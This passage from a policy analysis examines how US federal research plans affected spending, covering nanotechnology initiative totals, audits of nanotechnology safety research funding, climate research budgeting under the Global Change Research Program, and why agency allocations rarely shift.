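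Changes in what agencies count have also affected recent totals. In December 2024 NASA expected to report $11.5 million for fiscal 2024. Sixteen months later it reported $80.1 million, because it had begun including its science programs. Without the additional $68.6 million, the initiative would have grown 0.8 percent from 2023 to 2024 instead of 4 percent. The Energy Department's figure covered two of its offices in 2009 and five by 2024, including nuclear and fossil energy. The council acknowledges that nanotechnology is now so much a part of ordinary research that deciding what belongs in the total "can be challenging". In 2023 the President's science advisers recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the 2003 act.

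The Defense Department has again become one of the field's main supporters. Its reported spending has risen from less than $150 million in 2016 to a requested $394 million for 2026. The National Science and Technology Council presents this increase as a sign that the technology has matured and that agencies are putting it to use. The 2026 request would have given the department 9 percent more for nanotechnology while cutting the initiative as a whole by 32 percent. This follows the White House's general shift of research money from civilian agencies to the military.

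### Fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress did not vote on a total for nanotechnology in 2026, so nobody has published a figure for what it provided. It kept the budgets of the five largest research agencies within about 3 percent of their 2025 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service. If each agency kept nanotechnology's share of its budget unchanged, the 2026 total would be about $2.1 billion, some $650 million above the request. The agencies might not do that, because grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts have made it less certain that they will spend appropriations in the usual way.

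The National Science Foundation's (NSF) *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still listed the agency's 2026 nanotechnology funding as "TBD" (to be determined) in April 2026, more than two months after Congress had finished that year's spending bills. For 2027, NSF requested $131.1 million, the same as in its rejected 2026 request and 67.5 percent less than in 2025.

The budget request for NSF does not list nanotechnology as a priority, but a mention probably would not have protected it. NSF names advanced materials and manufacturing as a focus, yet the request would cut that area by 69.6 percent, compared with 55 percent for the foundation's regular budget as a whole.

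Congress may reject these cuts again. NIST (2026) reports that the House's draft for 2027 would give the institute $1,025 million, excluding earmarks, compared with the $854 million requested.

NSF's figures suggest that nanotechnology's share of the foundation's budget was falling long before these requests. It peaked at 7.1 percent in 2011, fell to 5.6 percent in 2015 and was 5.0 percent in 2024. The White House published new strategic plans in 2014 and 2021, and neither reversed the decline.

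### How much was new, and who was responsible

Reported nanotechnology spending rose by $1,284 million from 2000 to 2008, an increase that can be roughly divided by source. Spending would have risen by $160 million if it had grown as fast as the NSF and NIH budgets, about 60 percent, or by $270 million if it had doubled, as defense research nearly did. About $160 million more comes from the existing research that officials identified in 2002 and 2003 and from NIH's new counting method in 2008. That leaves between $850 million and $960 million of the increase.

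Some of the remainder must be unrecorded relabelling. If relabelling was as common as officials thought in 2002, and all of the 25 to 30 percent they mentioned was relabelling, then by 2008 agencies were spending $600 million to $720 million a year more on the field than background growth would explain. This is only a guess, since it extends one unverified estimate over eight years. But the basic conclusion would change only if relabelling accounted for most of the remainder, and the new laboratories and university centers make that unlikely.

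Most of this money was probably redirected, as nanotechnology took a larger share of budgets that were growing anyway. The defense earmarks and the stimulus funds are the clearest cases of added money, and Congress provided both for its own reasons.

The President's request for fiscal 2001 is the most likely cause of the increase. Spending jumped at all the main agencies in the year the request took effect, and the total was about 94 percent of the amount requested. The working group's plan deserves some of the credit, because it won the competition that put nanotechnology in the request. At that point it was an unpublished proposal with a price that OMB had accepted. The strategic plans issued from December 2004 onward had no such agreement, and growth slowed from 21 percent in 2005 to 13 percent in 2006 and 5 percent in 2007.

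Enthusiasm for the science, which had brought the agencies together, could still explain part of the 2001 jump. The best check would be to look at funding for the fields whose proposals lost the White House competition. Those fields presumably also had supporters inside the agencies but had no presidential request, so any growth in their funding after 2000 would show roughly how much nanotechnology funding would have grown without one.

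## Did nanotechnology safety research get the money it was promised?

The nanotechnology plans exist to promote the technology, but they also commit the government to studying its dangers. Some engineered particles are small enough to enter cells, and some may cross from the blood into the brain. Agencies call work on these risks environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. It is the closest precedent for federal AI safety research, which is also part of plans meant mainly to advance the technology.

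Agencies reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research in fiscal 2006 and $90.2 million in 2010. Auditors who read the individual projects found flaws in both totals, but spending on the projects they accepted still grew substantially, though by less than the agencies reported. By 2024, spending in the successor category had fallen to $53.9 million, and the President's request for 2026 would cut it to $15.5 million.

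### Three totals for 2006

In the spring of 2008, the available figures for government spending on nanotechnology environmental, health and safety (EHS) research in 2006 included $37.7 million, $68 million and $13 million.

The $37.7 million is the crosscut figure. According to GAO, the agencies began reporting EHS research separately in fiscal 2005 because of growing concern about the risks. They were supposed to count only projects "whose primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks". As in the rest of the crosscut, each agency decided for itself what qualified. OMB's analysts checked the agencies' totals for consistency but did not look at the projects behind them. NSF accounted for $21.0 million of the total, more than half.

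The $68 million figure comes from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*, published in February 2008. To prepare it, OMB asked agencies to list all their 2006 projects relevant to any of five categories of research need, and seven agencies listed 246 projects. This count was deliberately wider, and included general work on measuring nanomaterials and the parts of medical research that tested whether a new treatment was toxic. Measurement was the largest category, at $26.6 million. Only $1.1 million went to studying how much people and the environment are exposed to these materials, although a material's risk depends on exposure as much as on toxicity.

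The strategy's text explains that its count is broader than the crosscut. But the summary's conclusion that the government was supporting more EHS research than previously identified is true only under that broader definition.

The $13 million figure comes from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and the Pew Charitable Trusts launched in 2005. Its staff read the published abstracts of the same 246 projects, graded each one by its relevance to nanotechnology's risks, and then looked up the budgets in public sources. They judged 62 projects "highly relevant", according to the group's *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*. European countries had spent about $24 million on comparable work.

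Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, had earlier co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. In his testimony to the House science committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) agreed that all 246 projects had some relevance and that officials were right to list them. He objected that the list left out each project's cost and degree of relevance, so nobody could check what the $68 million had bought.

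The project's own result depended heavily on which grades and which projects it included.

| Count for fiscal 2006 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Crosscut: projects that agencies said were mainly about risk | 37.7 |
| Official strategy: all projects bearing on the five research needs | 68 |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies: highly relevant projects on the strategy's list | 12.8 |
| Same list, highly or substantially relevant | 28.9 |
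| The project's own, longer list, highly relevant | 20.4 |
| Longer list, highly or substantially relevant | 37.8 |

The last figure almost equals the crosscut total. That may be a coincidence, since the two counts may cover different projects, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was over which projects to count. The longer list also included risk research that officials had missed, so the government's figures left out some relevant work and included some that was only loosely related. The graders relied on short abstracts and were also asking Congress for more money. Still, they published their project list, which made their judgments easier to check than the government's.

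### The 2008 audit

Five senators asked GAO to examine the crosscut figure. Its auditors reviewed all 119 projects that five agencies had counted as EHS research in 2006, which accounted for 96 percent of the money. They independently read abstracts or grant applications, then asked the agencies about doubtful cases and changed their minds where the agencies had good evidence.

The auditors concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about risk. These cost $6.5 million, or about 18 percent of the money, leaving $30.5 million for the other 97. NSF had funded 20 of the 22, and those 20 made up 30 percent of its reported EHS spending. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, had funded the other two. The auditors accepted every project from NIH, NIST and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

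Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to address other hazards. NSF had funded research on better water filters and on cleaning up contaminated soil, and the NIOSH projects included sensors to detect toxic gases at work. Such research may improve safety, but it does not show whether nanomaterials themselves are dangerous. *Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) found that early federal environmental funding for nanotechnology, from 2000 to 2004, was limited and also went more to beneficial uses than to risks.

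Program managers attributed the misfiling to a change in the initiative's categories. From 2001 to 2004 the initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, and many of the 22 projects began under it. The interagency subcommittee dropped that category when it replaced its categories in 2005. The projects still had years to run, so managers put them under EHS, the closest category available. Agencies also had no instructions for splitting a project between categories, and only NSF, of the five, did so.

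The crosscut also left out relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no dedicated research budget, but from 2004 to 2007 it used operating funds for 15 projects on the safety of nanomaterials in products it regulates, including sunscreens. NIST counted just two projects as EHS research. Its acting director complained to GAO that this understated the agency's contribution, because any study of nanomaterial safety depends on NIST's much larger program for measuring the materials.

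GAO recommended better instructions for agencies. John Marburger, director of the White House science office, replied that the crosscut was "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that agencies already had more guidance on environmental, health and safety research than on perhaps any other field. He generally accepted the findings but denied that more detailed reporting rules would improve coordination. He agreed only to discuss the matter at future meetings.

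The Department of Health and Human Services raised the more basic objection that the auditors had not separated the initiative's own allocations from money that agencies had moved from other internal funds. The audit could therefore detect relabelling, but it could not show whether the $30.5 million was new money or had been redirected.

### The proposal for a 10 percent minimum

In 2006 Maynard called for $100 million over two years for nanotechnology safety research, when by his estimate the government was spending about $11 million a year, according to Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy money*. In April 2008 he asked Congress to reserve at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money for environmental, health and safety research. At least $50 million a year would go to specific questions that regulators and manufacturers needed answered soon, mostly through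 agencies such as EPA and NIOSH. The rest would support more exploratory work, mainly at NSF and NIH.

He also wanted a coordinator with the authority to move money between agencies. The agencies that most needed safety research had the least to spend on it. EPA and NIOSH were overstretched, he argued, and the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had no listed budget for it.

Officials had already rejected central control. In *Testimony to the House Subcommittee on Research and Science Education*, Clayton Teague (2007), who directed the initiative's coordinating office, gave the interagency working group's view that a central office would backfire. He warned that agencies would assume the new office was responsible and move their own money to other priorities, so total spending might fall. A single office would also lack the expertise spread across 20 agencies. GAO also thought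 that pooling the money would be hard under the existing budget system. Teague's warning is plausible, but a 10 percent minimum could have worked without a central office if Congress had applied it to each agency's nanotechnology spending.

Bart Gordon, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House science committee, included the 10 percent minimum in a draft bill to renew the nanotechnology program. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies estimated that the minimum would bring EHS research about $150 million a year.

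The minimum seems to have been dropped before the House passed the bill in June 2008. *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen Nanotechnology Safety Research*, from the House Science Committee Democrats, describes a requirement for a research plan with "detailed objectives and funding targets", which would have let the planners set the amounts. The committee's summary of the bill also mentions a public database of EHS projects. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 5940 National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) describes the bill as changing research guidelines and adding oversight. The Senate never took up the bill, so neither the minimum nor the weaker funding targets became law.

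In 2010, a 10 percent minimum for safety research would have come to $191 million, more than twice what the agencies reported spending. It would also have given them a reason to count loosely related work as safety research, since nobody had yet written clear rules on what qualified.

### Growth to 2010

The table shows the official figures by agency, in millions of dollars. The 2006 and 2010 figures cover EHS research, and GAO compiled them from the initiative's yearly reports. The figures for 2024 and the 2026 request come from the National Science and Technology Council and cover "responsible development", the category that has since replaced EHS research. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

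| Agency | 2006 | 2010 | 2024 | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 21.0 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| NIH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| EPA | 3.7 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| NIOSH | 3.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| FDA | not counted | 7.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| NIST | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Others | 1.6 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Total | 37.7 | 90.2 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Share of all nanotechnology spending | 2.8% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

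Reported spending more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, even after inflation, and came close to what the President had requested. For 2008 he asked for $58.6 million and the agencies reported $67.9 million. For 2009 he asked for $76 million and they reported $74.5 million, plus $12 million from the economic stimulus law. But the 2009 figure included $6.7 million from the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which the initiative's earlier reports had not covered. The request probably left them out too, in which case regular spending by the other agencies fell about $8 million short.

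One increase seems to have been smaller than expected. In May 2009 Maynard wrote on his blog that NIOSH was "poised to get $5 million in crisp new dollars" for research on workplace risks. NIOSH's reported EHS spending rose by $1.8 million in 2010, or by $3.1 million based on the updated figure it later gave GAO.

GAO audited nanotechnology safety research again in 2012. Its analysts read descriptions of 236 projects that seven agencies had counted as environmental, health, and safety research in 2010. They could not tell whether risk was the main subject of 43 projects (18 percent), which received $15.5 million. Because such judgments are subjective, the analysts called these projects unclear instead of miscounted, a slightly different standard from that of the 2008 audit.

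NSF again had the largest number of doubtful projects. They accounted for 20 of its 49 projects and 37 percent of its EHS money. Its officials told the auditors that they reported projects with some relevance to EHS, although the definition required risk to be the primary subject. More than half of NIST's projects were unclear, mostly because measurement research could fit in either of two categories. The FDA had counted all its nanotechnology research as EHS, including drug studies in which safety and effectiveness were hard to separate. Four years after GAO asked for better instructions, OMB's one-sentence definition was still the only written guidance.

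The two audits give a better measure of growth than the official totals. At the five agencies covered by both audits, projects that the auditors read and accepted as risk research received $30.5 million in 2006 and $71.7 million in 2010. About $8 million of the 2010 figure was NIH stimulus money. The remaining $64 million or so is an increase of about 80 percent after inflation, which is substantial but less than the growth in the official total.

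This growth varied widely between agencies. Spending on research that passed the audits rose from $3.6 million to $16.9 million at EPA, and from $5.6 million to about $18 million at NIH, excluding stimulus money. At NSF, the biggest funder in 2006, it rose from $14.7 million to $17.1 million, which only kept up with inflation.

It is unclear whether the total was enough, because the government never said how much was needed. In October 2011 the initiative published a new EHS strategy with detailed research needs. GAO found no estimate of what meeting them would cost and no targets or dates for judging progress. An official at the coordinating office said the initiative did not analyze costs because it did not control the agencies' money. GAO still recommended rough estimates so that Congress could compare spending with need. The White House science office neither agreed nor disagreed.

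In a GAO survey, researchers and companies generally approved of the strategy but reported a lack of funding. The survey covered people outside the federal government who had dealt with the initiative or knew the field. Of the 98 who rated the 2011 strategy, 79 thought it somewhat or very effective at addressing research needs. Of the 87 who answered a question about money, 77 said lack of funding was an obstacle to working with the agencies.

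### Who deserves credit for the increase?

Teague told the House in October 2007 that the growth reflected "intentional and systematic program development". He noted that every White House priorities memo since 2004 had highlighted EHS research. The memos may have helped, but they do not explain when spending grew. They could first have influenced the fiscal 2006 budget, when reported spending rose by only about 7 percent. It then rose by 28 percent in 2007 and 41 percent in 2008, though the memos had highlighted the subject throughout.

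The February 2008 strategy came too late to explain spending in those two years, because fiscal 2008 was already more than four months old and the President's 2009 request was out. Excluding stimulus money and the two newly counted agencies, spending did not grow in 2009. The 2010 budget was the first that agencies could draft after the strategy came out, and by the same measure spending rose by about a fifth that year, almost entirely at NIH and EPA. The strategy may have helped, but a new President had also taken office, and Congress had by then spent more than two years pressing agencies on the subject.

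Outside pressure seems to explain the earlier growth better. In 2006, Maynard called for $100 million, and he testified to the House science committee that September and again in October 2007. The House Committee on Science and Technology (2008) reported that advocacy groups and other outside organizations at the hearings were "unanimous" in asking for EHS research to get higher priority. The senators who commissioned GAO's first audit added to the pressure. The influence of advocates is hard to separate from that of Congress, because advocates supplied much of the evidence at the hearings and Congress was their most important audience.

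The regulators also had their own reasons to fund this research. By early 2008 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies listed more than 600 consumer products said to contain nanomaterials, and EPA needed data on what happens to these materials in soil and water. EPA ran joint grant competitions with other agencies and planned a center with NSF to study environmental effects, with funding of up to $5 million a year. EPA's funding for this research might have grown without any hearings, though probably not as quickly.

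Some of the 2008 increase may also have come from how agencies counted their spending. The total reported by the Defense, Energy and Agriculture departments rose from $0.1 million in 2007 to $7.0 million in 2008, which accounts for more than a third of that year's increase, and neither GAO audit covered them. NIH changed its counting method in the same year. The increases at EPA and NIOSH are more reliable because GAO accepted nearly all of their projects in both audits.

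I think advocates, Congress and the regulators' own needs did much more to increase spending than the published strategy did. But this rests only on the timing of the increases over a few years, so I can't rule out that agencies would have spent more anyway as nanomaterials reached the market.

### From 2010 to the 2026 request

The plan did not keep funding from falling in later years. Responsible development remains one of the initiative's five official goals, and the working group on health and environmental effects still meets. But the responsible development category received $53.9 million in 2024, 40 percent less than EHS research received in 2010, while reported nanotechnology spending as a whole grew by 18 percent. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 amount was less than half the 2010 amount.

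The categories are not identical. The initiative made environmental, health and safety research a separate program component area in December 2007. By 2011 it had eight areas, one of which combined education with research on ethical, legal and social questions. The current five include education and workforce training, but none clearly covers ethical and legal research, which is probably now counted under responsible development. If so, funding for risk research has fallen more steeply than the totals show.

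In 2010 the FDA reported all its nanotechnology research as environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. In 2024 it put only $1.7 million of $12.4 million under responsible development, so its smaller figure may not mean it did less safety work. Changes in counting cannot explain the fall at the EPA, which puts all its nanotechnology research under responsible development. The EPA's total was $4.3 million in 2024, a quarter of its EHS spending in 2010.

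The fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut funding for responsible development by 71 percent from its 2024 level, compared with 36 percent for nanotechnology as a whole. It would have cut foundational research by 32 percent and research infrastructure by 16 percent.

Most of the difference comes from which agencies do the safety work. If each agency's responsible development research had changed in proportion to its total nanotechnology spending, the category would still have fallen to about $24 million. The request would have ended nanotechnology research at NIOSH, all of which is about safety, and cut NSF's by 71 percent. The remaining $8 million or so of the cut comes from how agencies would have divided their nanotechnology budgets. NIH would have cut its responsible development research by 57 percent and its total nanotechnology research by 40 percent. NIST and the Defense Department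 would have stopped funding the category, even though the Defense Department's nanotechnology budget was due to rise.

Actual spending in 2026 may be much higher than $15.5 million. NIH and NSF account for two-thirds of the $49.1 million estimated for 2025, and Congress kept both agencies' 2026 budgets close to 2025 levels. But it set no separate sum for nanotechnology safety at either agency, so the agencies will decide how much to spend on it.

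## Did climate research plans change the climate research budget?

The U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) coordinates federal research on climate and other large-scale environmental change. In its first three years, the Office of Management and Budget reviewed the agencies' climate requests as one package, and the agencies agreed not to move the money to other uses. The program's reported budget doubled, from $660 million in fiscal 1990 to $1.3 billion in 1993. Much of that growth came from satellites NASA was already planning, so the joint review accounts for only part of the increase. The agencies made no such agreement for later strategic plans. Advisers repeatedly named research on how people cause climate change and respond to it as a priority, but its share of the money was smaller in 2006 than in 1991.

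### How the joint review worked

Congress first tried to coordinate climate research in 1978, with a law that created an interagency office. Departments could still prepare their climate budgets independently, and often did, according to the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010). In 1987 William Graham, the director of OSTP, set up a committee of agencies to plan the work together. At its first meeting, according to *This far and no further*, a history of the committee, OMB bluntly told the members not to expect new money, and the members refused to accept the leadership of the chairman, who soon left the government.

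By January 1989 the program was a presidential initiative with OMB's cooperation, and in 1990 Congress wrote it into law. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Change Research and NASA's Earth Observing System* (1993), a study by an office that then advised Congress, describes how the program's budget was set. OMB first sent agencies terms of reference for their proposals. Each agency then submitted detailed proposals to the interagency committee, which judged them on criteria such as scientific merit, cost and relevance to the program. The committee recommended amounts, asked the agencies for comments and sent OMB a joint recommendation. After a last round of negotiation, the White House presented one climate research budget that spelled out what each agency would do.

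Unlike an ordinary crosscut, this review came before the amounts were final. The agencies also agreed to "fence off" the climate money. Normally, an agency head whose budget came out lower than hoped could cut climate projects to save others, but the agreement prohibited this. In return, OMB committed to an overall level of climate funding for five years.

The fence bound the agencies but not Congress, where separate subcommittees still decided each agency's budget. Large international ocean studies depended on contributions from NASA, NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In one budget cycle, NASA received more than it had requested for these studies and the other two agencies received nothing, so NASA had to fill the gap. The Office of Technology Assessment found that each agency's share of the program stayed about the same from year to year, because Congress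 usually changed agency budgets by only small percentages. Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote his 1994 doctoral dissertation on the program, describes it for the think tank AEI as a sum of agency programs that are each funded through ordinary appropriations.

### What the growth consisted of

The largest early increase came in the President's request for fiscal 1991, which raised the total from $659 million to $1.034 billion (Pennisi, *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF*). But about 70 percent of the first proposed budget was for projects that agencies were already running, which left roughly $200 million for new work. The number of agencies taking part also rose, from seven in the 1991 request to eleven by 1993. Agencies that joined could bring existing research with them, so part of the later growth may also be old work relabelled as part of the program.

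NASA accounted for $921 million of the $1.3 billion in 1993, about 70 percent. NOAA had $67 million and the Interior Department $37.7 million. NASA's main project was the Earth Observing System, a set of satellites to measure the atmosphere, land, oceans and ice over many years. NASA had begun planning these new satellites in the 1980s, before the program existed, according to the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017). Congress approved the start of the project in October 1990, the same year it passed the climate research law. The program may have helped NASA win that approval, but the satellites probably also account for much of the program's size.

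The joint review also did not guarantee the satellites' budget. NASA had expected to spend $17 billion on the system through 2000, but by May 1993 it had scaled the project back several times in a year and a half, according to AIP's *Mission to Planet Earth May Be Vulnerable to NASA Budget Cuts* (1993).

Spending within the program matched the committee's official ranking of subjects. Climate and water systems came first and received about 43 percent of the 1993 budget. The second priority, the movement of carbon and other chemicals through the environment, received 24 percent, and ecosystems, the third, received 17 percent. Four lower priorities shared the remaining 16 percent. This match may not mean the ranking changed spending, because officials had shaped the program to fit what agencies were already doing or planning.

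The best evidence for joint review comes from the same committee's working group on mitigation and adaptation (ways to limit climate change and cope with its effects), which did not have it. The group had no authority to assemble a joint budget and was not a presidential initiative. It mostly catalogued existing projects, had no influence over which ones agencies funded, and had disappeared by 1992. However, the committee had kept this research out of the main program to separate science from policymaking, so agencies might have neglected it under any budget procedure.

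### After the fence came down

The ban on moving climate money ended in fiscal 1993. Several people at an Office of Technology Assessment workshop in February 1993 thought the new freedom made funding less stable and discouraged agencies other than NASA from contributing. Participants interviewed for the National Research Council's *Assessment of Impediments to Interagency Collaboration on Space and Earth Science Missions* (2011) also said the change had hurt the program. Jack Fellows, who headed OMB's science and space branch from 1984 to 1997, told the council that an interagency program's leaders need a central pool of about 10 to 15 percent of its budget to influence what agencies do.

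These witnesses knew the process well, but many had helped to run it. The budget totals show no sudden break. The President requested $1.47 billion for 1994, and the National Academies' *U.S. Climate Change Science Program* reports that the decline began only in 1996 and attributes most of it to falling NASA spending on climate observations. OMB's five-year commitment would have run out in about 1995, so the agreement may have kept the budget from falling until then. The timing fits equally well with a large satellite project passing its most expensive years.

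President Clinton replaced the council above the climate committee with the NSTC in late 1993. His science adviser, John Gibbons, said the new council would have "great powers of persuasion" over agency budgets, a much weaker control than a ban on moving money. W. Henry Lambright's *The Rise and Fall of Interagency Cooperation* (1997) already treated the program's best years as past.

Later accounts describe the agencies as largely in charge of climate spending. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favors more climate research, found that climate science budgeting became more decentralized over time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014* describes federal climate policy as built mostly from the bottom up, with spending that reflected each department's mission.

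### The 2003 plan and research on people

The 1990 law requires a new research plan at least every three years. The program produced its first strategic plan in 1989, its second in 2003 and its third in 2012. The law did not ensure that the program produced plans on schedule or had the money to carry them out.

The 2003 plan appeared after President George W. Bush had merged the program with his own Climate Change Research Initiative to form the Climate Change Science Program. The plan set five broad goals, including understanding how human societies adapt to climate change and helping people manage the risks. It also divided the research into seven elements, one of them on human contributions and responses. This field, which researchers call "human dimensions", covers how people's activities change the climate, how the changes affect people and what they do about it.

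In 2007 the National Research Council published the first evaluation of the program's progress. Its reviewers concluded that physical climate science was advancing well but human dimensions research lagged. The program's director could not allocate money across the thirteen agencies, and members of the interagency working groups often had little control over their own agencies' budgets. The reviewers therefore thought progress was most likely where the program's interests happened to match an agency's. An earlier National Academies review of the plan had noted the same complaint about the old program, which could do little more than encourage agencies to cooperate.

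The table gives the evaluation's figures for fiscal 2006, in millions of dollars. The research column leaves out NASA's satellites, which have their own column, and the President's initiative.

| Research element | Research | NASA satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Climate variability and change | 286.9 | 136.9 |
| Atmospheric composition | 170.1 | 62.9 |
| Water cycle | 137.9 | 119.4 |
| Ecosystems | 115.8 | 49.0 |
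| Carbon cycle | 113.2 | 89.4 |
| Land use and land cover | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Human dimensions | 25–30 | 0 |

The official figure for the last element was $147.6 million, about five times as much. The National Research Council found that it included $62.8 million for NASA programs that supply data to decision makers and $57.2 million for NIH research on the health effects of ultraviolet radiation. Neither is research on how people cause or respond to climate change.

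The lower figure is also an estimate. A committee that advises on human dimensions research asked the agencies what they spent on it, and all of them struggled to answer, according to the National Research Council's *Supplemental Information on Human Contributions and Responses*. Officials disagreed about what belonged in the field, and their accounting systems could not separate it out. EPA could only give a range of $1 million to $10 million. NASA reported zero, because all its relevant work was decision support. Even at the top of every agency's range, the total is about $31 million. Another $9 million that NSF spent on broader studies of people and nature would bring it to $40 million, little more than a quarter of the official figure.

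Human dimensions research was short of money from the start. In 1990, when it had 3 percent of the proposed 1991 budget, reviewers called it the most critically underfunded part of the program. Two years later another National Research Council report recommended 5 percent and explained how to spend the extra money. By 2006 the share was about 2 percent, according to Stern and Wilbanks in *Fundamental Research Priorities to Improve the Understanding of Human Dimensions*. The field had roughly $31 million in the 1991 request and at most about the same in 2006, so it probably lost at least a third of its buying power. By the official figure, its share would instead have almost tripled, to 9 percent.

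Stern and Wilbanks list nine reports from 1992 to 2005 written mainly to identify research directions in the field. They conclude that "careful priority setting alone has made little difference" to what agencies fund. Both worked for the committee that promotes this research, Stern as staff and Wilbanks as chair, so they had a reason to see it as neglected. But the evaluation's separate reviewers largely agreed with them.

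Several obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the plans. Few climate agencies other than NSF regarded basic social science as part of their job, and few had the staff to choose good projects. University departments rewarded social scientists for working on their own disciplines' questions, which discouraged them from applying. The field was also too small to lobby effectively, as advocates of nanotechnology safety research had done.

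The plan did not protect its best-funded subjects either. Long-term climate observation was one of its central commitments, yet agencies cancelled or seriously delayed several satellite sensors. The 2007 reviewers considered this perhaps the greatest threat to the program. Its leaders could argue with an agency that dropped a sensor, but they could not pay for it themselves.

### What counts as climate money

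The program's yearly crosscut covers only research. OMB published separate, broader reports on federal climate spending, which also covered technology to reduce emissions, aid to other countries and tax breaks. GAO reviewed the reports for 1993 to 2004 and found that OMB had changed what it counted without explaining why. For example, the 2003 figures included $83 million for the Defense Department, for which earlier reports had listed nothing.

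John Stephenson of GAO told a House committee in 2006 that these changes made it hard to tell a real increase from a wider definition. In his testimony, *Greater Clarity and Consistency Are Needed in Reporting Federal Climate Change Funding*, he also attributed 81 percent of the reported growth to the Energy Department and NASA. The trend for the whole government therefore depended largely on what those two agencies decided to fund or count.

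Most of the money also went to programs with more than one purpose. In 2018 GAO identified 18 programs that existed mainly to deal with climate change, and they made up about 6 percent of the climate funding that their agencies had reported for fiscal 2017.

Even the research program's initial budget is uncertain. The White House's figure for 1990 was about $660 million, or roughly $1.1 billion in 2008 dollars. The National Research Council's 2010 report gives $2.2 billion for that year, also in 2008 dollars, presumably because it used a wider definition of the program. Spending in 2008 was $1.8 billion, which is about two-thirds more than the first figure and almost a fifth less than the second. Neither comparison is reliable without knowing which projects each count included.

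### When presidents change

New presidents have changed the program's name and emphasis more visibly than its total budget. The Bush administration proposed $40 million for its Climate Change Research Initiative in 2003 and $182 million in 2004, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Climate Change*. These were requests, and the initiative was a small part of a program whose reported total was about $1.7 billion in 2006. The original name returned after 2008. President Obama's 2012 plan gave more attention to helping officials use the research, which the 2003 plan had also emphasized.

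According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump's fiscal 2018 budget largely left out funding levels for the climate program and some others, though some of the work still appeared in the agencies' own budget documents. The NSTC continued to publish crosscut tables for climate, computing and nanotechnology research over the following years. GAO's *Federal Research and Development* (2022) reports that these initiatives and a newer quantum science program together accounted for roughly $14 billion in 2020, and that their combined funding had grown over the decade. Climate research may not have shared in that growth, but a program's omission from the President's budget is poor evidence that its funding was cut.

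The second Trump administration has intervened more directly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that on June 10, 2025, the program's website listed the program's operations and structure as under review, and that by July 2 the site was inactive. The 1990 law still requires the research program and a national climate assessment every four years, and only Congress can change those requirements.

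The money goes directly to the agencies, so closing the program's coordinating office would save little and would not by itself stop any research. Climate research in fiscal 2026 depends much more on how NASA, NSF, NOAA and the Energy Department use their own appropriations.

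## What moves money inside an agency?

Most of a research agency's money goes to the subjects that received it the year before. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) found in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* that, across 46 diseases, NIH's spending in 2008 accounted for 88 percent of the variation in its spending in 2019. Officials and lawmakers have tried to change this with calls for proposals on named topics, guaranteed shares of funding, plans that come with a budget, and spending targets in law.

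A guaranteed share of funding for research on the ethics of genetics has lasted more than thirty years. NIH's Office of AIDS Research has a plan and a budget tied to it, and in 2015 it ruled that 242 grants should lose their AIDS money. Calls for proposals also work, but they are expensive when few scientists work on related topics. Spending targets had the least effect. For fiscal 2023 to 2026, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) about 58 percent of what it had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

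### Why spending stays where it is

An agency usually promises a grant for several years and pays for it one year at a time, so each new budget goes first to grants from earlier years. In fiscal 2025, for example, NIH spent $1,887 million on AIDS research projects, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026), and 76 percent of that went to grants that were already running. Only $356 million went to grants that had competed that year, and some of those were probably renewals of older projects. Steering a quarter of the competitive money to a new subject would have moved less than 5 percent of the total.

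Scientists choose the subject of much of the research that does compete for funding, because agencies accept unsolicited proposals. According to the appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), specialists in the applicant's field judge each NIH proposal, which then competes for money within one institute, such as the cancer institute. Neither step involves weighing one institute's mission against another's. Congress does that when it sets the institutes' budgets, and Ballreich and colleagues found that the budgets in 2008 were highly correlated with those in 2019.

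Peer review can also reduce funding for a subject that a plan favors. NSF's request for fiscal 2015, the first after the 2014 nanotechnology plan, included less money for foundational nanotechnology research, for applications and for environmental, health and safety research. Morse's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Funding Provides Insight into Nanomanufacturing Goals and Priorities* attributes the decreases partly to how unsolicited proposals fared in peer review and partly to co-funding from other agencies. The same request increased funding for joint initiatives on sensors and on sharing nanotechnology data. NSF could decide in advance to spend more on these initiatives, but its spending on the other categories depended on which proposals arrived and how reviewers scored them.

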